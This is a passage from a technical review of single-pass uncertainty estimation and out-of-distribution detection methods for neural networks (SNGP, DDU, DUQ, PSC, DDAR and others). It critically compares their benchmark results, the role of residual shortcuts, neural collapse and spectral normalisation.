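| SNGP | Distance | 92.5 | 86.1 | 83.3 |
| DDU | Distance | 66.3 | 63.8 | 67.3 |
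| MIR | Reconstruction | 91.6 | 84.0 | 79.0 |
| DCU | Contrastive learning | 99.2 | 92.1 | 79.4 |
| PostNet | Spread-out features | – | – | 78.4 |

DCU was the best OOD detector by a wide margin, but it was barely better than softmax entropy at finding errors. Monte Carlo dropout was the best at finding errors but only average at detecting OOD images, so a high score on one task does not reliably predict a high score on the other.

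Postels and colleagues explain the gap by noting that features contain information unrelated to whether a prediction is correct. For example, a car in heavy rain may have unusual features and still be easy to recognise. Conversely, an upside-down handwritten 6 looks familiar because it resembles an ordinary 9, but the network gets its label wrong.

DDU did poorly on errors partly because of how this benchmark tests it. Mukhoti and colleagues designed DDU to use density for OOD inputs and softmax entropy for ambiguous ones, but the benchmark uses density for both tasks.

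DDU's OOD scores are harder to explain. Mukhoti and colleagues reported 97.86% on house numbers with a Wide ResNet, over 30 points higher than in the benchmark. The choice of network probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because they also found that DDU beat softmax entropy with a ResNet-50. A difference in implementation or tuning seems more likely, so the benchmark is weak evidence against DDU.

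The ensemble's 75.8% on CIFAR-100 also looks odd because it is lower than the ensemble's 87.5% on STL-10, a dataset that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. Every other method except DDU did better on CIFAR-100 than on STL-10, so the ensemble's two scores may be swapped in the published table. If so, DCU, which does not constrain distances, is the only method that beat the ensemble on both house numbers and CIFAR-100.

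### Driving scenes at dusk

Postels and colleagues then applied some of the methods to segmentation. They used a 50-layer residual network and driving scenes from CARLA, a simulator that let them lower the sun from overhead to below the horizon or increase the rain. This time they measured how well each method's score separated wrongly labelled pixels from correctly labelled ones. The AUROC was 86.3% for the ensemble, 85.4% for softmax entropy, 85.3% for SNGP, 84.3% for Monte Carlo dropout, 74.4% for MIR and 46.7% for DDU, which is slightly worse than guessing.

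Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP is the only one of the single-pass methods that consistently beats softmax entropy. It did so on the corrupted CIFAR images and on corrupted street photographs, but it was marginally behind softmax entropy in the simulator, which was meant to be the more realistic test.

Comparing MIR and DDU is informative because both fit Gaussians to the features of a residual network and differ mainly in how they try to prevent collapse. MIR detected errors better on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and in the simulator, and the two were about equal on the street photographs. MIR's use of reconstruction may therefore prevent collapse better than DDU's approach, though DDU's unexplained OOD scores make this uncertain.

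Single-pass methods are still faster than methods that need several passes. On CIFAR-10, SNGP took 0.44 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.36 for an ordinary network and 5.17 for Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes.

### Varying the strength of the constraint

If these methods work because they enforce sensitivity, a stronger constraint should give better uncertainty estimates, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues tested this on MNIST by training networks with different constraint strengths and rotating the test digits in 20-degree steps up to 180 degrees.

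They measured the quality of the uncertainty with rAULC. This score is calculated by sorting the predictions from most to least certain and taking the accuracy of the first one, the first two, the first three and so on. rAULC is the average gain of these accuracies over a random order, divided by the gain from a perfect order. It is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. For example, four predictions in the order right, wrong, right, wrong have an rAULC of 0.57.

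The rank correlation between regularization strength and rAULC was 0.96 for MIR, 0.61 for SNGP, −0.43 for DDU and −0.83 for DUQ. The signs for SNGP and DDU are ambiguous because a lower spectral coefficient means a stronger constraint. Postels and colleagues found a clear positive trend only for MIR, and found the same pattern when they tested OOD detection on MNIST. They suspect that the distance constraints fail because pixel distances mean little for images.

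This is weaker evidence against enforced sensitivity than it seems, because the networks had three fully connected hidden layers and no shortcuts. Postels and colleagues themselves list residual layers as a requirement for SNGP and DDU. Without shortcuts, a lower coefficient makes a network smoother but not more sensitive, and may encourage collapse.

DUQ's gradient penalty does not need shortcuts, so its result is more relevant. A stronger penalty went with clearly worse uncertainty estimates. Postels and colleagues chose the penalty weight with the lowest validation loss, which was zero on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The DUQ scores in the table therefore probably come from a network with no sensitivity constraint. This selection rule makes a weight of zero more likely because the penalty conflicts with the classification loss. Van Amersfoort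 and colleagues used a different rule and chose 0.5.

### Residual networks without their shortcuts

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) compared residual networks without shortcuts, with shortcuts, and with both shortcuts and spectral normalisation. This isolates the effect of the shortcuts better than the comparison between VGG-16 and a Wide ResNet in the DDU experiments. The uncertainty estimates came from either DUE or NatPN, which trains the network together with a density model on its features.

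The clearest result comes from a toy problem with two classes of points that differ only in their horizontal coordinate. The network lost the vertical coordinate without shortcuts but kept it with shortcuts alone, and adding spectral normalisation with a loose limit made little difference. Charpentier and colleagues attribute most of the protection against collapse to the shortcuts. A reconstruction penalty like MIR's did not prevent the collapse.

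This is the most direct evidence so far that shortcuts can keep a trained network sensitive without any cap on its weights. However, the input had only two coordinates and each of the encoder's four layers had 128 units. The network therefore never had to reduce the number of dimensions, as an image classifier does. Shortcuts alone also did less well in the SNGP tests on two-dimensional data.

The image results are less favourable. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks with both shortcuts and normalisation detected OOD images better than those without shortcuts. On CIFAR-100 and on Camelyon, a dataset of tissue images, the improvement was not significant. The improvement also varied between OOD datasets. Charpentier and colleagues did not measure feature distances on images, so their results do not show whether the shortcuts failed to prevent collapse on the harder datasets or prevented it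 without helping detection.

Charpentier and colleagues also found that constrained networks trained on plain digits were worse than unconstrained ones at classifying coloured digits, made by setting one of the three colour channels to zero. This is probably because a network that has to react to colour can let it influence the predicted digit.

This trade-off is partly built into the benchmark, because the coloured digits are also among the OOD images that the detector should flag. A system is therefore expected to recognise a picture of a 7 and also report the same picture as unfamiliar. One system could do both, but the more its features respond to colour, the harder it is for the classifier to ignore colour. As in van Amersfoort and colleagues' example of the planet's temperature, the right choice depends on what the network's users need.

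### Pretraining and the choice of density

Other design choices seem to have changed the detection scores more than the constraints did. Charpentier and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100 and averaged the AUROC over five OOD datasets. Pretraining on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 raised the average from 81.7% to 90.2% with DUE and from 76.9% to 89.1% with NatPN. One of the five datasets, STL-10, takes its photographs from ImageNet, but this overlap can't explain the whole gain, because DUE also improved from 78.8% to 92.2% on images of house numbers.

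Replacing the pretrained ResNet-50 with a newer convolutional network or with Swin, a transformer, changed the averages by at most 1.2 points. All three designs have shortcuts, so this comparison does not test networks without them.

The density estimation method mattered even more than pretraining. With an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-100, a more flexible density model raised NatPN's average from 51.0% to 72.9%. In another test with such a network, NatPN had an AUROC of only 28.9% on photographs of faces. It usually rated the faces as more familiar than the CIFAR-100 test images, even though the network had shortcut connections.

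Charpentier and colleagues multiplied all the values in the house-number images by 255, which should make the images trivial to detect. The convolutional networks reached 100%, but Swin reached only 93.3% with NatPN and 97.5% with DUE. Layer normalisation probably caused Swin's lower scores. It subtracts the mean of a position's features and divides by their standard deviation. Swin does this right after its first layer, which removes most of the change in scale before the first shortcut, so the shortcuts can pass on little of it.

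### VGG-13 and a vision transformer

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared about 20 detection scores on a VGG-13 network that they trained from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer (ViT) that they fine-tuned. A ViT cuts an image into patches and processes them with attention layers. The training datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and Tiny-ImageNet.

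The benchmark sorts OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups using CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, for example, CIFAR-100 is in the near group, images of house numbers are in the middle group, and photographs of textures are in the far group.

Their main measure, AUGRC, combines the two tasks that Postels and colleagues tested separately. It is the share of all inputs that the system accepts but gets wrong, averaged over all possible thresholds. Every OOD image counts as wrong, and a lower AUGRC is better. In the OOD tests, they left out ID images that the network misclassified, so that flagging ordinary errors would not improve a score's results.

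The statistical analysis has three steps:

1. The Friedman test ranks the scores within each test condition and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain.
2. Pairwise tests then look for differences between individual scores, with a correction for the large number of comparisons and a significance level of 0.05.
3. An algorithm collects the scores into groups in which no two differ significantly.

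This produces a group of joint winners, which is more honest than naming a single winner when the differences are small.

The best detection scores differed between networks. On VGG-13, scores based on the size of the logits did well on near OOD data. On the middle and far groups, the best scores mostly used the geometry of the features, such as their similarity to typical features of a class or their distance from the boundaries between classes. On the ViT, two other scores were consistently among the best. GradNorm measures the size of the gradients an image produces, and the other measures the error when the image's features are reconstructed from the main patterns in the training features.

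The number of classes also affected whether Monte Carlo dropout helped. The best result with dropout beat the best result without it on all nine test sets for networks trained on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, but on only one of nine for networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has 10.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that detection depends primarily on the learned features and not on how sophisticated the score is. Their tests, which ranked the scores separately for each network, support the narrower claim that the best score depends on the features. They don't show how much detection would improve with better features. The pretraining results of Charpentier and colleagues support the broader conclusion more directly.

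The comparison is at most suggestive for the claim about residual connections. VGG-13 has no shortcuts, while a ViT has one around every attention layer and every fully connected block. Scores based on distance or similarity were more often among the best on VGG-13 than on the ViT, the opposite of what one would expect if shortcuts made distances between features useful. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute this to neural collapse, in which the training images of each class end up with nearly the same features. The collapse was more pronounced in VGG-13, especially on Tiny-ImageNet.

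Distances could still work better on the ViT than on VGG-13, because a method can rank high on VGG-13 with a low score. The two networks also differ in pretraining and in almost every part of their design. Comparing VGG-13 with a residual network trained from scratch in the same way would show more about the effect of shortcuts than comparing it with the ViT.

One result held for both networks. Scores computed from the softmax probabilities were the best at finding ordinary errors on ID images, although more specialised scores did better on most OOD data. This matches the gap that Postels and colleagues found between the two tasks. It also supports DDU's original design, which uses a separate score for each task.

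## Methods that find sensitivity elsewhere or relax the constraint

In the benchmarks, a stronger distance constraint did not clearly improve uncertainty estimates. Spectral normalisation and the gradient penalty also require special training. Several later methods avoid or replace these constraints. Some were tested on networks without shortcuts, which helps show whether a detector needs them.

### Neural collapse

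When a classifier keeps training after it has stopped making mistakes on the training images, its last-layer features tend to settle into a simple pattern. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this pattern, neural collapse, in 2020. It has four parts:

- NC1: the features of each class shrink towards their class mean.
- NC2: the class means end up equally far from the overall mean and at equal angles to one another.
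- NC3: the classifier's weights for each class line up with the class mean.
- NC4: the classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, measure the first part with the ratio

tr(Σ_W) / tr(Σ_T).

The numerator is the average squared distance from a training image's features to its class mean, and the denominator is the average squared distance to the overall mean. The ratio is 0 if every class has shrunk to a point and 1 if all the class means coincide. For example, if a single feature has means of −1 and 1 for two classes and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each, the ratio is 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2. Jimenez and Katzfuss treat any layer with a ratio below 0.2 as collapsed.

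Neural collapse works against sensitivity because two different cat images with identical features violate the sensitivity inequality for every positive L1. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that the collapsed pattern minimises the usual classification loss under mild conditions. The loss therefore pushes the network towards collapse, even when it has shortcuts.

Neural collapse differs from feature collapse because it concerns training images of the same class, not OOD images. A network could map each class to a single point and still map OOD images elsewhere.

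### Taking the features from an earlier layer

Neural collapse is usually strongest in the last layers, so Jimenez and Katzfuss look for an earlier layer that has not collapsed. Their method, probabilistic skip connections (PSC), leaves the trained network unchanged:

1. For each layer, compute the ratio above and the accuracy of a simple classifier that picks the class with the nearest mean.
2. Among the layers with a ratio above 0.2, choose the one with the highest accuracy. If the ratio is very close to 0.2, combine the layers just before and after the collapse.
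3. Compress the chosen layer's output to a shorter feature vector.
4. Fit a Gaussian to each class, as DDU does, and train a new linear classifier on the same vectors.

The ratio is a proxy for sensitivity, and the accuracy is a proxy for smoothness. Without the accuracy condition, the method might select a layer close to the raw pixels, where distances mean little.

In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the chosen layer outputs 131,072 numbers per image, about 43 times as many as the image contains, so Smith and colleagues' dimension-counting theorem does not rule out sensitivity at this layer. But a full covariance matrix would have 17 billion entries, so Jimenez and Katzfuss ignore correlations between channels and compress the output with a Tucker decomposition, which finds the main patterns across channels and positions. The compression discards dimensions again, but it does this after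 training and without an objective that rewards merging images of the same class.

The ratio is only a loose test of sensitivity, because it measures how the variation that remains in the features is divided within and between classes, and it can rise while information is lost. In the two-dimensional toy problem, the single feature x1 has a ratio of about 0.36 and separates the classes almost perfectly, so it would pass both conditions even though it contains no information about x2. The compression step raised the ResNet-50's ratio from 0.28 to 0.50, although compressing features cannot restore information about the input.

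Jimenez and Katzfuss also used the ratio to study spectral normalisation. With a coefficient of 3, the ResNet-50's ratio stayed above 0.2 until the final layer. Without normalisation, the ratio fell below 0.2 earlier, but some layers before that point classified about as well as the final layer. Spectral normalisation therefore seems to postpone collapse, and a user can get a similar result without it by stopping at an earlier layer. This delay could explain why normalisation sometimes helps at coefficients too high for the block theorem to apply.

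A small experiment in the supplement repeats the toy problem with a narrow network whose two-unit layers all have residual connections. With a tight spectral cap, the last layer before the classifier still separated two inputs that differed only in x2. With a looser cap, the two inputs merged in that layer, although an earlier layer kept them apart. Residual connections therefore did not guarantee sensitivity, even at constant width. Charpentier and colleagues found that residual connections alone preserved such a coordinate, but their layers had 128 units. The results may differ because a two-unit layer can keep x2 only in directions it also needs for classification.

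### Residual networks and VGG-16

For the main OOD test, Jimenez and Katzfuss repeated the Dirty-MNIST experiment from the DDU paper, with clean and ambiguous digits as training data and clothing as OOD data. They included the case that Mukhoti and colleagues had left out, a ResNet-18 without spectral normalisation. The second column of results shows how well softmax entropy separates ambiguous digits from clean ones:

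| Network | Features used | Clothing as OOD, density (AUROC) | Ambiguous digits, entropy (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Last layer | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | Last layer | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-18 | Earlier layer (PSC) | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16 | Last layer | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16 | Earlier layer (PSC) | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Spectral normalisation made no visible difference to the residual network's OOD score, so the high score in the DDU paper did not depend on normalisation. The test could not have shown much improvement, though, because the network already scored 0.99 without it.

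The VGG-16 result matters more for the claim about shortcuts, because VGG-16 has none. Its earlier layer still separated digits from clothing at least as well as any residual network did, so a detector does not need shortcuts if it can use features from the right depth. The result also suggests why VGG-16 did worse than residual networks in DDU's ablation, which used only the last layer. VGG-16 kept the relevant differences in its earlier layer, but a residual network may carry them further.

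However, PSC changes how the features are processed as well as which layer they come from. It rescales and compresses them before fitting the density, while the ordinary VGG-16 score uses the last layer's features unchanged. Applying the same compression to the last layer would separate the two effects. Digits and clothing are also easy to tell apart. For the harder CIFAR-10 dataset, Jimenez and Katzfuss report accuracy and calibration but no OOD scores.

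The calibration results are still useful, because they compare the same Wide ResNet with and without normalisation over ten runs. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.023 without normalisation, 0.022 with it and 0.005 with PSC. PSC also lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 95.8%. Part of PSC's improvement may come from its new classifier, which averages over uncertainty in its own weights, rather than from the earlier layer.

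### Prototypes in place of a Lipschitz constraint

Other methods still use the last layer but drop the Lipschitz constraint. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) instead compares features with a set of learned reference vectors, or prototypes. One motive was concern that existing protections against feature collapse overfit the uncertainty estimate to OOD detection.

Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, develop this approach into a method called DDAR. They argue that small Lipschitz constants themselves cause feature collapse. If x is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and f outputs one number and has Lipschitz constant τ, then

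P(|f(x) − E f(x)| > s) ≤ 2·exp(−s²/(2τ²σ²)).

A smaller τ therefore keeps the outputs closer to their mean. The inequality is correct, but the conclusion about collapse does not follow from it. Replacing f(x) = x1 with f(x) = 0.1·x1 makes τ ten times smaller and moves all outputs closer together, yet it merges no additional inputs. The Mahalanobis distance would be the same for both functions. The function f(x) = 1000·x1 has a large τ but still discards x2.

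DDAR computes the cosine similarity between the feature vector and each prototype, which depends on the angle between them. It applies the function exp(−s) to each similarity s and passes the results to DUQ's class centroids and kernel. Training adjusts the prototypes together with the network. Two extra loss terms are meant to keep the prototypes apart and make each image draw on several of them. (As printed, the first term has the wrong sign and would pull the prototypes together, which is probably a misprint.)

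Zhang and colleagues say that this layer preserves distances because its outputs satisfy an upper Lipschitz limit, but preserving distances also requires a lower limit. The layer has no lower limit because cosine similarity ignores length, so the feature vectors z and 10z give the same outputs. The upper limit also fails near zero, where a tiny step from z to −z reverses the sign of every similarity. DDAR may work well in practice, but the bi-Lipschitz condition can't be the reason, because DDAR doesn't satisfy it.

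In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the OOD scores are slightly better than those of earlier single-pass methods. The table gives AUROC in per cent. The OOD inputs are images of house numbers for the image networks and requests outside the 150 known kinds for BERT.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 92.8 | 76.3 | 89.7 |
| DUQ | 93.9 | 77.7 | 91.7 |
| SNGP | 94.0 | 82.1 | 96.9 |
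| DDU | 93.6 | 82.6 | – |
| Ensemble of ten | 94.7 | 83.2 | 96.4 |
| DDAR, 64 prototypes | 94.7 | 82.6 | 96.1 |
| DDAR, 256 prototypes | 94.9 | 82.9 | 96.9 |

DDAR's 0.3-point lead over DDU on CIFAR-100 is smaller than the reported variation between runs, which is 0.8 to 0.9 points for both methods. Mukhoti and colleagues, using a Wide ResNet, reported DDU scores 4 to 5 points higher than those of Zhang and colleagues on both datasets. DDAR therefore improved only on Zhang and colleagues' runs of DDU.

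Both extra loss terms seem useful. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 81.3% with only the term meant to separate the prototypes, 82.2% with only the other term, and 82.9% with both. Changing their shared weight from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the AUROC to 80.1%, a drop larger than DDAR's lead over any of the constrained methods except DUQ.

These tests do not support the claim that DDAR works with any architecture, because none of them uses a network described as having no shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues state that their image experiments used the same network as their two moons test, with 12 residual layers of 128 units. That description is probably wrong, since such a small fully connected network is unlikely to reach the reported 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10. BERT, which they also tested, has shortcuts too.

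The two moons test provides some evidence against relying on shortcuts alone. In the feature space of an ordinary network, apparently with the same 12 residual layers, both classes and the OOD points fell almost on a single line, whereas they remained separate in DDAR's. The plots show only the two directions with the most variation, so smaller differences may remain in the other 126 directions.

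### Features scaled to length one

In *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022) made a much simpler change, adding L2 normalisation to the residual networks used for DDU. L2 normalisation divides every feature vector by its length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). This removes any difference in length and makes the network strictly less sensitive.

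OOD detection still improved substantially. Haas and colleagues matched or exceeded the scores of the DDU benchmark in a small fraction of its training time. Detection also varied less between random starting points. Even the weakest configuration with the normalisation had a higher mean and minimum AUROC than the strongest configuration without it.

The normalisation made neural collapse happen earlier in training, and Haas and colleagues link this to the better detection, though they do not claim it is the only cause. *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features* (2022) also reports earlier collapse with normalisation. A ResNet-18 with normalised features classified all its CIFAR-100 training images correctly about 10 to 20 epochs sooner than one without, and its classes became compact faster.

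Compact classes could help a density-based detector. Suppose an OOD image lies at a distance of 1 from the nearest class mean. If the features of that class have a standard deviation of 0.5, the image is two standard deviations away and looks ordinary. If the standard deviation falls to 0.1, the image is ten standard deviations away. This advantage disappears if the network also pulls the OOD image towards the class, and neural collapse does not prevent this.

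Later papers differ on what the result means. *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites Haas and colleagues as finding that neural collapse harms OOD detection and that normalisation partly prevents this, but the abstract by Haas and colleagues links early collapse to better detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes the link correctly but finds that compact classes are not always useful. In its experiments, CenterLoss, which penalises the distance between each image's features and its class centre, made OOD detection worse. L2 normalisation combined with Mahalanobis distances on features at several scales did better. That method also used more features, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference was due to the penalty.

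*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* also builds a detector, using the observation that under neural collapse, centred ID features line up with the classifier's weights. Its score combines this alignment with the length of the feature vector. L2 normalisation helps DDU's density but would discard that length, so it could make this detector less effective.

### Limits on the smallest and largest singular values

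In a network without shortcuts, spectral normalisation limits only how far a layer can stretch a difference. Venkataramanan and Denzler (2025), in *Distance-informed Neural Processes*, also limit how far it can shrink one. For each layer, they add to the loss

max(0, λ₁ − σ_min)² + max(0, σ_max − λ₂)²,

where σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest singular values of the layer's weight matrix. With λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1.5, for example, a layer with singular values from 0.2 to 1.8 adds 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. A layer whose singular values all lie between 0.5 and 1.5 adds nothing. An iterative method estimates the two values in about 5 to 10 rounds, so training does not require a full decomposition of every matrix.

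The penalty also needs an activation function that never maps different numbers to the same value, such as a leaky ReLU. The approach is sound for layers of constant width, but the layers' lower limits multiply, as they do in residual blocks. Thirteen layers with σ_min = 0.5 can shrink the difference between two inputs to about 0.0001 of its original size, before the activation functions shrink it further.

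The guarantee fails when a layer has fewer outputs than inputs. Venkataramanan and Denzler compute the singular values from WWᵀ or WᵀW, whichever is smaller, which for such a layer leaves out the directions that W maps to zero. For example, W = (1 0) maps (x1, x2) to x1. Its only computed singular value is 1, so the layer incurs no penalty as long as λ₁ ≤ 1 ≤ λ₂, even though it discards x2. Smith and colleagues' theorem therefore still applies to VGG-16 trained with this penalty.

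Within these limits, the penalty improved detection. Venkataramanan and Denzler used it in a neural process, a model that bases each prediction on a set of labelled examples and gives more weight to those with similar features. VGG-16 supplied the image features. For CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as OOD data, they compared several constraints within the same model, averaging over ten runs:

| Constraint | Accuracy | OOD detection (AUPR) |
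|---|---|---|
| None | 92.08% | 87.85% |
| Orthogonal weights | 90.96% | 88.64% |
| Two-sided gradient penalty | 90.90% | 88.92% |
| Largest singular value only | 91.42% | 89.73% |
| Smallest and largest singular values | 91.97% | 90.58% |

An ordinary VGG-16 classifier had an AUPR of 80.96%. Most of the improvement to 90.58% came from the neural process, which reached 87.85% without any constraint. The two-sided penalty added the other 2.73 points. Limiting only the largest singular value accounts for 1.88 of these, although this does not protect a network without shortcuts from collapse. Only the remaining 0.85 points are evidence that the lower limit helps. The lower limit did not reduce accuracy, whereas the gradient penalty reduced it by more than a point.

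### Shortcuts in a graph network

The sources so far treat shortcuts as helpful or at least harmless. Xing and Burschka (2024), in *Understanding Human Activity with Uncertainty Measure for Novelty in Graph Convolutional Networks*, argue that ordinary shortcuts "blur" distances between features and so impair OOD detection. They propose applying spectral normalisation to the shortcut instead of the learned layers it bypasses. Their network recognises human activities from the positions of body joints and nearby objects, which it treats as the nodes of a graph.

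They trained the network on the Bimanual Actions dataset, which shows people using both hands for everyday tasks, and fitted a Gaussian to the features of each action. One OOD set consisted of furniture assembly recordings from the IKEA Assembly dataset. The other was a noisy version of the test data in which half of the information was corrupted or missing. The results are averages over ten runs:

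| Shortcuts | Accuracy | Furniture assembly (AUROC) | Noisy data (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.46% | 93.04% | 41.11% |
| Ordinary | 89.34% | 72.82% | 83.74% |
| With spectral normalisation | 88.44% | 99.39% | 90.19% |

Adding ordinary shortcuts lowered the AUROC on furniture assembly by 20 points but raised it on noisy data by 43. Xing and Burschka attribute this to shortcuts making the network react more to meaningful changes, in which they include the noise, and less to OOD inputs. The distinction seems forced, because a detector should flag both sets. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that residual connections help preserve input distances.

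The mixed scores do not show that shortcuts blur distances in general. The shortcuts also raised accuracy by almost 14 points, so the networks probably learned very different features. The furniture recordings are also an unusual OOD set because their positions are two-dimensional, while those in Bimanual Actions are three-dimensional. A detector might separate the datasets by format without recognising any unfamiliar action.

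Testing different spectral coefficients gave better evidence for the narrower claim that these shortcuts need a cap. The AUROC on furniture assembly was above 99% with coefficients of 2 and 3, but fell to 89.81% with 4 and 85.26% with 5, while accuracy rose slightly. This is roughly what we would expect if overly strong shortcuts were harming detection. The result does not transfer directly to identity shortcuts, because Xing and Burschka assume in their analysis that the shortcut is a learned layer with weights W. An identity shortcut has no weights to cap, and all its singular values are already 1.

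Their proof does not support the broader claim either. It gives β_r − β_m as a lower limit on the factor by which a block scales distances, where β_r and β_m are the Lipschitz constants of the shortcut and the learned part. But the limit needs the smallest factor by which the shortcut can scale a distance, and β_r is the largest. If the shortcut keeps x1 and drops x2, and the learned part outputs zero, then β_r − β_m = 1 although the block has lost x2. As with projection shortcuts, the correct limit uses the smallest singular value of W, which spectral normalisation does not raise.
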